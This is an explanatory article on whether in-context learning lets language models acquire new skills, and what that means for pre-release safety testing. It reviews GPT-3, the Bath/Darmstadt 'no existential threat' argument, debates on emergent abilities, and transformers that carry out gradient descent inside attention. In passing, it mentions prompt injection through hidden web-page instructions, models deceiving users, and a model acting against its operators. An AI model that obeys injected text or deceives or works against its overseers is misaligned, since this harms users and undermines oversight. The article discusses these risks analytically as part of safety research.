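# Whether in-context learning amounts to acquiring new skills for safety purposes

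## What in-context learning is and what would count as acquiring a skill

In-context learning happens when a language model gets better at a task because of material in its prompt, with no change to the model. For example, a model often answers a problem better when the user pastes twenty solved problems above it. Researchers disagree about whether the model has then acquired a skill or has only received better directions for using one it already had. The disagreement matters for AI safety because developers and governments judge how dangerous a model is largely by testing it before release. A model that picks up skills after release could do things those tests did not cover.

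A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly when its predictions are wrong. Shorter stages follow, such as training on instructions paired with good responses. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, so the model uses the same ones for every request.

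Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time: the request, any attached documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which the software adds to the context before the next pass. During a pass, an operation called attention scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token and blends in information from them in proportion to the scores. The network computes these scores anew for every text, so the same fixed weights can produce very different behaviour after different prompts.

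### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Much of the interest in the subject dates from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. At the time, people usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which changes the weights through further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues kept the weights fixed. They put an instruction, some demonstrations or both into the context window and let the model continue the text. They called the setting zero-shot when there were no demonstrations, one-shot when there was one, and few-shot when there were as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Some windows now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, enough for whole books.

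"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, pretraining, the model develops a broad set of skills and pattern-recognition abilities. In the inner loop, which takes place within the forward pass over a single text, the model uses them to adapt to the task or recognise it. "In-context learning" is the paper's term for the inner loop.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether in-context learning could produce anything new by using tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training data. Each of the five tasks distorted 10,000 common words in a different way, and the model had to recover the originals.

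| Task | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between the letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Unscramble a word, first two and last two letters in place | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Restore a word whose letters have rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Unscramble a word, only first and last letters in place | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

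Brown and colleagues concluded that the model appears to learn these tasks at test time, though they could not rule out that the training data contained something similar. Reversal, in the bottom row, was an exception, since a hundred examples did not improve performance.

Other gains in the same paper look different. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 76.2% without examples to 86.4% with them. Without examples, the model has no indication that the answer must be exactly one word, so it gives some probability to longer continuations that would also make sense. The examples made the format clear, but they probably did not teach GPT-3 to understand passages.

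Brown and colleagues left open whether few-shot learning creates new abilities or locates existing ones, and described a spectrum between the two. They reasoned that translation must be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words and using made-up ones seem likely to be learned "de novo". They also found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models grew. If that pattern holds, a test without examples understates large models' abilities more than small models'.

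### Examples, instructions, documents and feedback

Worked examples are only one kind of material that can help. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, propose counting any case in which earlier context improves later predictions in a way that training has prepared the model for. Their condition compares two ideal predictors. One has access to everything observed so far, $o_1,\dots,o_t$, and the other only to the current observation and its position in the sequence. Context matters when the better-informed predictor has the lower expected error:

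$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_1,\dots,o_t))] < \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_t,t))]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible predictor given the information in brackets, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error.

Four kinds of material meet this condition, and they differ in how much of the task someone else has already worked out for the model. Examples show inputs with their correct outputs, and the model has to infer the relation between them. Instructions describe the task, which helps only if the model can carry out the steps. Lampinen and colleagues note that a description sometimes works nearly as well as examples. Documents, such as a manual or a grammar of an unfamiliar language, supply facts or rules that nobody has turned into a task. The GPT-3 paper includes a small version of this, in which the model received a definition of a made-up word such as "Gigamuru" and had to use the word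 in a sentence. Feedback consists of the results of the model's own attempts, such as an error message, a score, or a move that loses the game. The model's actions generate part of this material, so no teacher needs to know the answer in advance.

This category is so broad that showing in-context learning took place is only weak evidence that a model acquired a skill. Lampinen and colleagues include simple memory, where a model stores a pattern it has never seen before and reproduces it later, though they grant that this hardly seems to count as learning. They also report that a list of problems without solutions can improve performance substantially, perhaps because it cues skills the model already has.

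### Efficient acquisition or lasting change

Part of the dispute is about the word "learning", whose meaning was already disputed before language models existed. *Learning* (Lövdén, Hansson and Voits, 2026), a review by three psychologists, cites an earlier count of more than 50 definitions across psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Some definitions are functional, based on a change in behaviour, and others are structural, based on a change inside the learner. The psychologists propose a definition that combines the two: a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change in a way that alters what it can do and how it reacts to that information.

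Whether in-context learning counts as acquiring a skill depends on what one includes in the system. Twenty examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, but they change its internal activity and behaviour for as long as they stay in the context window.

In a stricter tradition, an effect counts as learning only if it has some permanence. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), who study human training, say it must be able to "survive the removal of the manipulation in question". The review *Learning versus performance* (2015) gives the practical reason, which is that performance during training is often an unreliable guide to what people will retain. By this standard, a model that performs well only while the examples are in its context has not learned. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare current language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep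 their old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. They argue that such a model acquires no new knowledge or skill unless the information is still in its short-term memory.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, started from a different concern. Developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score says little about the system's ability to handle something new. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accordingly defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or in plainer words the rate at which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty. Each task contributes roughly

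$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty measures how much a solution that works in the test must differ from the simplest solution that worked during practice. If two systems reach the same skill from the same starting point, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

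That ratio does not include how long a skill lasts. Chollet's basic model resets the system between tasks for simplicity, though he notes that others could extend it to lifelong learning. The system only has to produce a solution that works, unchanged, on new cases. A language model that infers a rule from ten examples and applies it correctly to a hundred new cases has acquired a skill in this sense, even if it retains nothing after the session ends.

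Neither view quite suits a safety assessment. Chollet's formula gives a model less credit for a skill that came easily because pretraining had supplied most of the knowledge, but how easily a model acquired a dangerous skill doesn't make the skill less dangerous. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises two further problems: the definition ignores whether a system sets its own goals, and the puzzles built on it may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) partly addresses the first problem with games whose objective the player must work out. The lasting-change view excludes temporary abilities, which can still do harm while they last.

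### Four tests

It is more useful to split the question into four, since a system can pass on one and fail on another.

*Novelty* is whether the model lacked the ability before it was given the material. The evidence is the model's score on the same task without the material, ideally with a check that it understood what it was being asked to do.

*Generality* is whether the ability works on cases the material did not contain. Researchers who study human skill measure this with transfer tests. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, which covers physiotherapy and medical education, describes these as tests of a newly learned procedure in a different situation, such as a similar task under time pressure.

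*Persistence* is whether the ability outlasts the context. The human counterpart is a retention test, given after a rest of hours or days so that temporary effects can fade. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing an ability before the agent acquires it, immediately afterwards and again after later updates, alongside matched runs in which the agent's memory is reset. A single good score at the end of a long history cannot show when the benefit appeared, or whether it disappeared and came back.

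*Autonomy* is whether the system chose to learn and found the material itself. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) contrast AI models with children, who choose what to attend to, when to watch and when to try things out. They write that models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, because human experts select the data, design the training and rebuild the model when it no longer fits its surroundings. This is mostly true of the weights, but it overlooks what a model can pick up within its context, where an agent with a search tool can already fetch some of its own material.

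### An invented rule

Suppose an experimenter makes up a rule for sorting parcel codes such as "T47". A code is a "vek" if its two digits add up to an odd number and a "mol" otherwise. The two labels are equally common. Without examples, a model labels 50% of codes correctly. With forty labelled codes in its prompt, it reaches 90%, and when the experimenter deletes them, it falls back to 50%. The learning gain, meaning the score with prior experience of the task minus the score without it, is 40 percentage points. These numbers are invented for illustration.

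The model seems to meet the novelty criterion, since 50% is chance accuracy, but it may have lacked only the meaning of "vek", which nobody could guess. It could very likely add two digits and recognise an odd number before it received any examples. The experimenter can check by replacing the examples with a one-sentence statement of the rule. If accuracy jumps to 90%, the examples probably served to pick out a procedure the model already had.

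If the model scored 90% on codes that were among the forty in the prompt, it could have copied the answers. Scoring 90% on new codes would mean it had learned something that generalizes. Three-digit codes would be a harder test of generality, and a drop to 50% on them would suggest that the model had learned something narrower than the experimenter's rule.

The model fails on persistence, and the deletion is the kind of removal Schmidt and Bjork meant. If the software instead saves the forty examples to a file and loads them at the start of every session, accuracy is 90% each time. The model and its file together have then retained the rule, although the weights have still retained nothing, so whether the test for persistence is passed depends on whether it is applied to the weights alone or to the model with its file.

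It also fails on autonomy, because the experimenter invented the task, labelled the codes and put them in the prompt. Suppose instead that an agent is told to ship parcels and finds that the depot rejects half of them. It tries both labels on a few dozen codes, notes which label the depot accepts for each and works from its notes. The gain could be the same 40 points, but this case would not fail on autonomy, because the agent decided that it needed the rule and gathered the evidence for it, even though a person supplied the goal.

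### Why the answer matters to a risk assessor

Someone deciding whether to release a model must judge how far its current test results apply to what it can do later. If in-context learning only brings out abilities the model already has, careful testing with good prompts can in principle find them. If it can add abilities, the results hold only for the material the testers thought to include in their prompts. In the parcel example, an assessor who tested with an empty prompt would conclude that the model cannot sort codes, even though any user could get it to do so by supplying forty labelled parcels.

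Assessment has become harder in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, and that reliable testing before deployment has become more difficult. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. Deployed systems also change in use. *DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents that deal with outside parties on a person's behalf, lists memory, rules, skills and workflows among the things a system may update after a job. Evaluating only the weights would miss all of these updates. The framework calls for comparing the versions before and after the update on independent tasks.

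How much each test matters depends on the threat. A malicious user will choose the documents and put them in the prompt, so a model's lack of autonomy offers no protection, and persistence hardly matters if one session is enough to do the damage. If the model itself might act against its operators, autonomy matters a great deal, because no one else would supply the material it learns from. Persistence then determines whether the model must start again every session or can build on what it worked out in the last one.

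## The argument that models without independent learning pose no existential threat

In August 2024, the University of Bath (2024) announced that large language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. The announcement accompanied *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a paper by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues in Britain and Germany. According to the announcement, models follow instructions and use language well but cannot master new skills without explicit instruction. They therefore remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" even as developers train them on more data, although people can still misuse them. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author at Bath, added that regulating AI on the basis of perceived existential threats would be premature.

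Iryna Gurevych, who led the research at Darmstadt, made a narrower claim. She said in TU Darmstadt's *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024) that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". In her view, the evidence did not support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking skills that people associate with particular threats. Her claim is about the evidence so far, and the "(yet)" in the title allows that later models may differ, whereas "inherently safe" also covers models that nobody has built.

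The broader argument has five premises:

1. The abilities that seem to appear unexpectedly in large models come from in-context learning, together with memory and proficiency in language.
2. Instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses, adds no fundamentally new abilities. Chatbots therefore have the same limits as base models, which have had pretraining and nothing more.
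3. In-context learning depends on the prompt, so people control what a model does.
4. Larger models will follow detailed prompts better but are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning.
5. A model that lacks independent learning and complex reasoning cannot pose an existential threat.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The first premise is part of a dispute that began two years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance as models grow, then climbs steeply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, while LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. If nobody can predict such a jump by studying smaller models, a dangerous ability could also appear without warning. Wei and colleagues mentioned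 inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as risks that might emerge in future models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. If errors are independent, which is a simplification, then

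$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

For a five-token answer, raising $p$ from 50% to 80% and then to 95% raises accuracy from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. The model improves steadily on each token, but its accuracy on the test stays near zero at first and then rises rapidly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% appeared under two measures. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full credit if the model rated the correct option most likely and none otherwise. They also created an artificial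 jump in image-recognition networks by counting a success only when the network classified every image in a set correctly.

This does not explain every case, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. All three improved only after the model's error at predicting text fell below a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a cleaner but more artificial example, in which a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve a retrieval problem of a given difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026),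 a work on deep learning theory, sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and test subsets, and if there is a mechanism to explain it.

Like the Bath researchers, Schaeffer thought his finding eased a safety fear. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he said there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts" in bigger models. But many harms are all-or-nothing. A ten-step break-in may fail if any step fails. A model that completes each step 80% of the time would finish about 11% of attempts, while one with a 95% success rate per step would finish about 60%. The danger can therefore rise sharply even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Jason Wei has made a similar point about arithmetic, saying that what matters is whether the answer is right, according to Quanta Magazine's *How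 Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when, so the abilities are in that sense still unpredictable.

### What the Bath and Darmstadt experiments found

Lu and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on the prompt rather than the scoring. According to a summary that a reader posted online soon after the 2023 preprint, the researchers ran over 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks with 18 models, ranging from 60 million to 175 billion weights. They compared models with and without instruction tuning, and prompts with and without worked examples. Instruction-tuned models that received examples showed the familiar jumps, while models with neither tuning nor examples generally did not. After the researchers allowed for these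 and other biasing factors, only 2 of 14 supposedly emergent tasks still showed emergence.

They interpreted the results to mean that larger models are better at using what is in the prompt. At some size this ability becomes strong enough for a particular task, and the score rises. Instruction tuning then lets the model do something similar when the prompt contains only a request. Their evidence was that the tasks base models could solve with examples overlapped heavily with those instruction-tuned models could solve without them.

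The finding explains many emergent abilities but does not show that they are unreal. Wei and colleagues had explicitly counted as emergent those abilities that appear only when a prompt contains examples, and their main graphs showed tasks of that kind. If large models can solve a problem when given twenty examples and small ones cannot, the large models have an ability the small ones lack, even if it disappears without the examples.

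A second difficulty is that a base model given no examples may fail only because the prompt does not make the task clear. This probably explains some of GPT-3's errors on the missing-word test LAMBADA. In such cases, a higher score with examples does not prove that the examples taught the skill. Other experiments test directly whether they do.

### Whether instruction tuning adds anything new

Three of the same researchers then tested the second premise in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and one Mistral model. The largest had 13 billion weights. Their standard tuning used 20,000 samples from 37 language tasks. They then compared the tuned models, given no examples in the prompt, with the original base models, given examples.

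The two groups tended to do well and badly on the same tasks, and the correlation was statistically significant. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that pretraining data limits what both kinds of model can do, and that claims of an existential threat are overstated.

The rank correlation used here cannot establish a limit, because it compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. Suppose a base model scores 10%, 20% and 30% on three tasks, and a tuned model scores 60%, 75% and 90%. The rank correlation is perfect, although tuning has added at least 50 points on each task. The correlation may arise because some tasks are harder than others for any model, just as two students of different ability may find the same exam questions hard.

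The scores themselves are more informative. These are averages for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, in per cent:

| Task | Base model, no examples | Base model, real examples | Base model, machine-written examples | Tuned model, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 33.9 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 80.7 |
| QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 51.5 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 61.7 |
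| Social IQA: questions about social situations | 36.9 | 63.7 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | 18.9 | 28.7 | 21.2 | 26.6 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics problems | 0.7 | 58.2 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

The bottom three rows support the premise. On these tasks, which are unlike any in the tuning data, the tuned model did no better than the base model given real examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that no tuned model solved a task of this type that the base model could not solve from examples.

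The top two rows support the opposite conclusion. SNLI was among the tuning tasks, so the researchers consider a direct comparison of scores unfair. That is reasonable if the aim is to study generalisation, but the SNLI result also shows that further training can add a great deal of skill that a few examples do not. QNLI was not among the tuning tasks, though related tasks were. Guessing would score 50% on QNLI, so examples did not help the base model, while the tuned model gained about ten points.

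The results therefore show that light tuning did not take small models far beyond their pretraining, but not that heavier or different training would also fail. Another experiment in the paper supports the claim that the models depend on their pretraining data. When the researchers translated the Social IQA prompts into Scottish Gaelic, both the tuned model and the base model with examples fell to about chance. But developers can add Gaelic, chemistry or computer security to the training data, so a limit that comes from one model's data is weak evidence about what the next model can do.

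### Who writes the prompt

The third premise, that people control a model because it depends on its prompt, is the weakest. Even if models need explicit instructions, anyone with access can supply them. The University of Bath concedes in its announcement that people could misuse models this way for fake news and fraud. The experiments give no reason to think malicious instructions work only for those purposes.

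Software also writes prompts. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions and places the results, such as web pages, error messages and replies from other programs, in the model's context. A person may choose the overall goal without seeing any of this text. An instruction hidden in a web page enters the context the same way as one from the operator.

The model's own output is also part of its context, and large models can do better because of text they have written themselves. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In the results they cite, this beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more.

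One experiment by Bigoulaeva and colleagues goes further, although they designed it for another purpose. They trained a model to write two worked examples for whatever task it received, then gave those examples to a base model. On school mathematics problems, the base model's score rose from 0.7% to 52.0%, close to the 58.2% it reached with real examples (see the table's column of machine-written examples). The researchers still chose the task and connected the two models, so this was not fully independent learning, but no person wrote the examples that raised the score. The machine-written examples helped much less on logical deduction, so the method does not work for every task.

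Tayyar Madabushi now acknowledges part of the problem. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) propose that models solve tasks by "context-directed extrapolation", in which the prompt selects relevant patterns from the training data and the model extends them to the case at hand. They argue that models will never gain agency through in-context learning because what a model does is always limited to the user's input. However, a version dated October 2026 excludes agents and models with tools from these claims, and those are the systems for which control through the prompt is most in doubt. The reason given is that feedback, stored information and outside computation can materially change what a system can do.

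Commenters had raised a related objection online when the preprint appeared. One argued that people should be more worried if the paper was right. If most of the surprising abilities of language models come from prompting, better prompts could probably draw out many undiscovered abilities from existing models without further training.

Tayyar Madabushi replied that the paper addressed one specific fear, that models have latent hazardous abilities they might use on their own. He saw no evidence that models could plan or reason independently of what their prompts required. He thought that experiments in which models appeared to deceive their users reflected careful prompt engineering rather than an active attempt to deceive. He agreed that the abilities depend on prompts but thought this made them less mysterious. He argued that in-context learning strengthens predictably with scale, so its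 growth does not imply that unknowable abilities such as deception or planning will also appear.

This addresses the fear that a model will start acting without any prompt, but not the commenter's worry about what a determined person could get a model to do. Predictable growth in the general ability to use prompts also doesn't show which tasks the next model will manage. Wei and colleagues wrote that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks that models can perform from examples. This sort of control protects people only to the extent that someone trustworthy controls everything that enters the context.

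### The forecast about complex reasoning

The fourth premise is a prediction, and results have since contradicted it. In its announcement, the University of Bath called it "highly unlikely" that these models would gain complex reasoning skills as they grew. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check in which two different proof checkers found no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

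A model could not have recalled this proof from its training data, because no proof existed. It could have drawn on published mathematics, as human mathematicians do, so Bonial and colleagues could still call the result extrapolation from training data. But if such extrapolation can help settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics, calling a model's abilities extrapolation is no reason to think they are modest. The proof is weaker evidence about autonomy, because Alpöge worked with the model and the problem was already well known.

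Bonial and colleagues rely partly on much older evidence for the limits of models' reasoning. They cite a 2023 study in which the best models, versions of Google's Flan-T5, scored 0.4 at spotting social blunders in short stories, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. They also cite tests in which models did worse when researchers changed a familiar task, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9. These results are about the models of that time, and treating them as limits on later models repeats an earlier mistake. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might be responsible, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and 540 billion weights.

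Defenders of the 2024 paper can reply that the models that now reason well were trained differently. Developers have made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train models to work through long problems before answering. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats these reasoning models separately and connects their abilities to reinforcement learning and to search at the time of use. Lu and colleagues tested none of these models, so their finding could be right about scale and instruction tuning even though a third method later produced complex reasoning.

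That defence is fair to the experiments and to Gurevych's claim about the evidence available in 2024. It does not support the conclusion that developers could keep building and deploying language models without safety concerns, because that conclusion depended on what developers would do next, and they were free to change the training. The defence also undermines the fifth premise. Reinforcement learning takes place before release, and people control it by choosing the problems and the scoring, so a model trained this way may still be unable to learn independently once its weights are fixed. But it still has the skill, and a user or an agent program can use that skill through a prompt.

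## How a transformer can run a learning algorithm without changing its weights

A model with fixed weights can still learn during a session, because the weights can contain a procedure for learning. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula that fits a straight line to a column of figures can produce a new line whenever someone enters new figures, without the formula itself changing. Since 2022, researchers have shown that transformers, the networks behind most large language models, can run such procedures within a forward pass. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers and from linear regression, which is fitting a simple rule to numerical examples. It is much less clear whether large language models do the same with ordinary text.

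### One learning step in one attention layer

In linear regression, each example pairs a list of numbers $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$. A hidden rule produces the answer by multiplying each number by its own fixed coefficient and adding the results. This rule is a dot product, $y = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the list of coefficients. The learner sees $N$ examples and has to predict the answer for a new input, $x_q$.

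One way to find the coefficients is gradient descent, the same kind of algorithm that developers use to train the networks themselves. It starts from a guess, measures the error on the examples, and moves the guess in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The construction that von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) give in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* uses half the average squared error:

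$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

Its gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

If every coefficient starts at zero, the term $w \cdot x_i$ vanishes. One step of size $\eta$ against the gradient then gives the coefficients $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the new input is

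$$w_1 \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

The right-hand side contains no coefficients. It sums the known answers, each in proportion to how well its input matches the new one, and an attention layer can compute this sum. The layer uses its fixed weights to compute a key and a value from each example and a query from the new input. It scores each example by the dot product of its key with the query, then sums the values in proportion to their scores. If the weights select $x_i$ as the key, $y_i$ as the value and $x_q$ as the query, and scale the total by $\eta/N$, the layer's output equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

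In their construction, von Oswald and colleagues make one important simplification to real transformers by leaving out softmax, the function that ordinary attention uses to turn scores into positive shares that add up to one. The result is known as linear attention.

Suppose the prompt contains two examples, $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,1) \to 1$, and asks for the answer to $(1,1)$. The hidden rule is to double the first number and add the second, so the correct answer is 3. The new input has a dot product of 1 with both examples, so the layer predicts

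$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,(2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1) = 1.5\,\eta$$

A step size of 1 gives 1.5, which is halfway there, and a step size of 2 gives the correct 3.

Further layers can take further steps. In the construction, each layer also subtracts from every example's answer the part that the latest step explains, so the next layer works on what remains. With a step size of 1, the example develops as follows:

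| Layers | Unexplained parts of the two answers | Prediction for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 2.625 |

A single step can be exact here only because the two inputs are at right angles and have the same length. If the second example were $(1,1) \to 3$, which follows the same rule, one step of any size would produce coefficients in the ratio 5 to 3 instead of the true 2 to 1, so the network would need more layers.

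The fixed weights don't encode this particular rule. Given the examples $(1,0) \to 7$ and $(0,1) \to 4$, the same layer with a step size of 2 would predict 11, again correctly. By the test of novelty, the layer acquires something from the prompt that it did not have, though its weights limit it to fitting linear rules. Von Oswald and colleagues extend this to curves by placing an ordinary feed-forward network before the attention layer. The network transforms the inputs so that a linear rule on the transformed inputs can describe a curve, and they used this combination to fit sine waves.

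### What small trained transformers do

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them. Several groups therefore trained small transformers only on random regression problems and examined the resulting models.

In an early experiment, reported in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues compared a transformer with least squares, the standard method, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. Their problems had 20 coefficients, so 20 examples without errors were just enough to determine the rule. With 20 examples, least squares made no error and the transformer had a normalised squared error of 0.02, which fell to 0.0006 with 40 examples. The transformer could do this for rules very different from those in its training, so it had not simply memorised the training rules.

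Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten examples of ten numbers each, never repeating a problem, and examined its weights as well as its predictions. On 10,000 test problems, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with one step of gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the construction, and a layer that used the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way, because a step size tuned to small inputs overshoots on large ones.

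This is good evidence for that one layer, but the trained networks matched gradient descent less closely as they became more realistic. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues had to add a transformation of the inputs between steps to reproduce the networks' behaviour. The match was worse with softmax attention. The researchers expected their findings to explain "only a limited part of a complex process". They also called their trained networks inner optimizers, which raises the separate question of whether such a process has goals of its own.

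Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) supplied a proof for the single layer, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. Preconditioning means taking longer steps in some directions than in others, which helps when some inputs vary much more than others. They assumed that the inputs follow a bell-curve distribution and that the prompt contains $n$ examples. The best possible weights for a linear attention layer then carry out one step of gradient descent whose size, in a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, is

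$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With many examples, the step size approaches $1/\lambda_i$, so the layer takes short steps where inputs vary a lot and long steps where they vary little. With few examples, the second term makes every step shorter. For two examples of two numbers, each with a variance of 1, the formula gives a step size of 0.4. A layer with that step size would predict 0.6 instead of 3 on the worked example above. The step is smaller because the layer's weights have to suit random problems on average, and a step size of 2 would overshoot badly on many of them.

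For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues proved only that some settings of the weights at which training could stop correspond to several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, not that these settings are the best ones. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) studied a network that applies the same linear attention layer repeatedly. They proved that, given enough examples, the network with the best weights carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent per repetition. They also proved that an idealised form of training gets close to those weights in a simple case.

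The other main experiment used full transformers with softmax attention. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained networks on problems with eight coefficients and 40 examples, then compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. The best network, which had 16 layers, made predictions very close to those of least squares and much further from those of a single gradient step or of methods that copy the answers of the most similar examples.

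The best-fitting method depended on the number of layers. A one-layer network was closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, a variant of least squares that favours small coefficients, and those with eight or more were closest to ordinary least squares. The same training can therefore produce different learning methods in networks of different sizes, so a large model may not learn from its prompt the way a small one does.

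Akyürek and colleagues also looked for signs of the calculation inside a trained network by training a second network, called a probe, to read particular quantities from the first one's internal activity. On problems with four coefficients, the probe could recover the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from around layer 7 and the estimated coefficients from around layer 12. Standard methods would compute them in the same order. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to make its prediction.

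Different methods can give the same answer, so we can't tell which method a network uses just by matching its predictions to those of a known method. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that approximate ridge regression and least squares to any precision. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer that approximates the exact algebraic solution to a simple regression problem without following a gradient.

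### Where the learned methods fail

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) challenged the earlier reading of these experiments. They trained a transformer on problems with 20 coefficients, but the inputs varied in only 10 of the 20 possible directions, as points on a floor vary in length and breadth but not height. They then tested it on inputs that varied in the other 10 directions and on inputs that varied in all 20.

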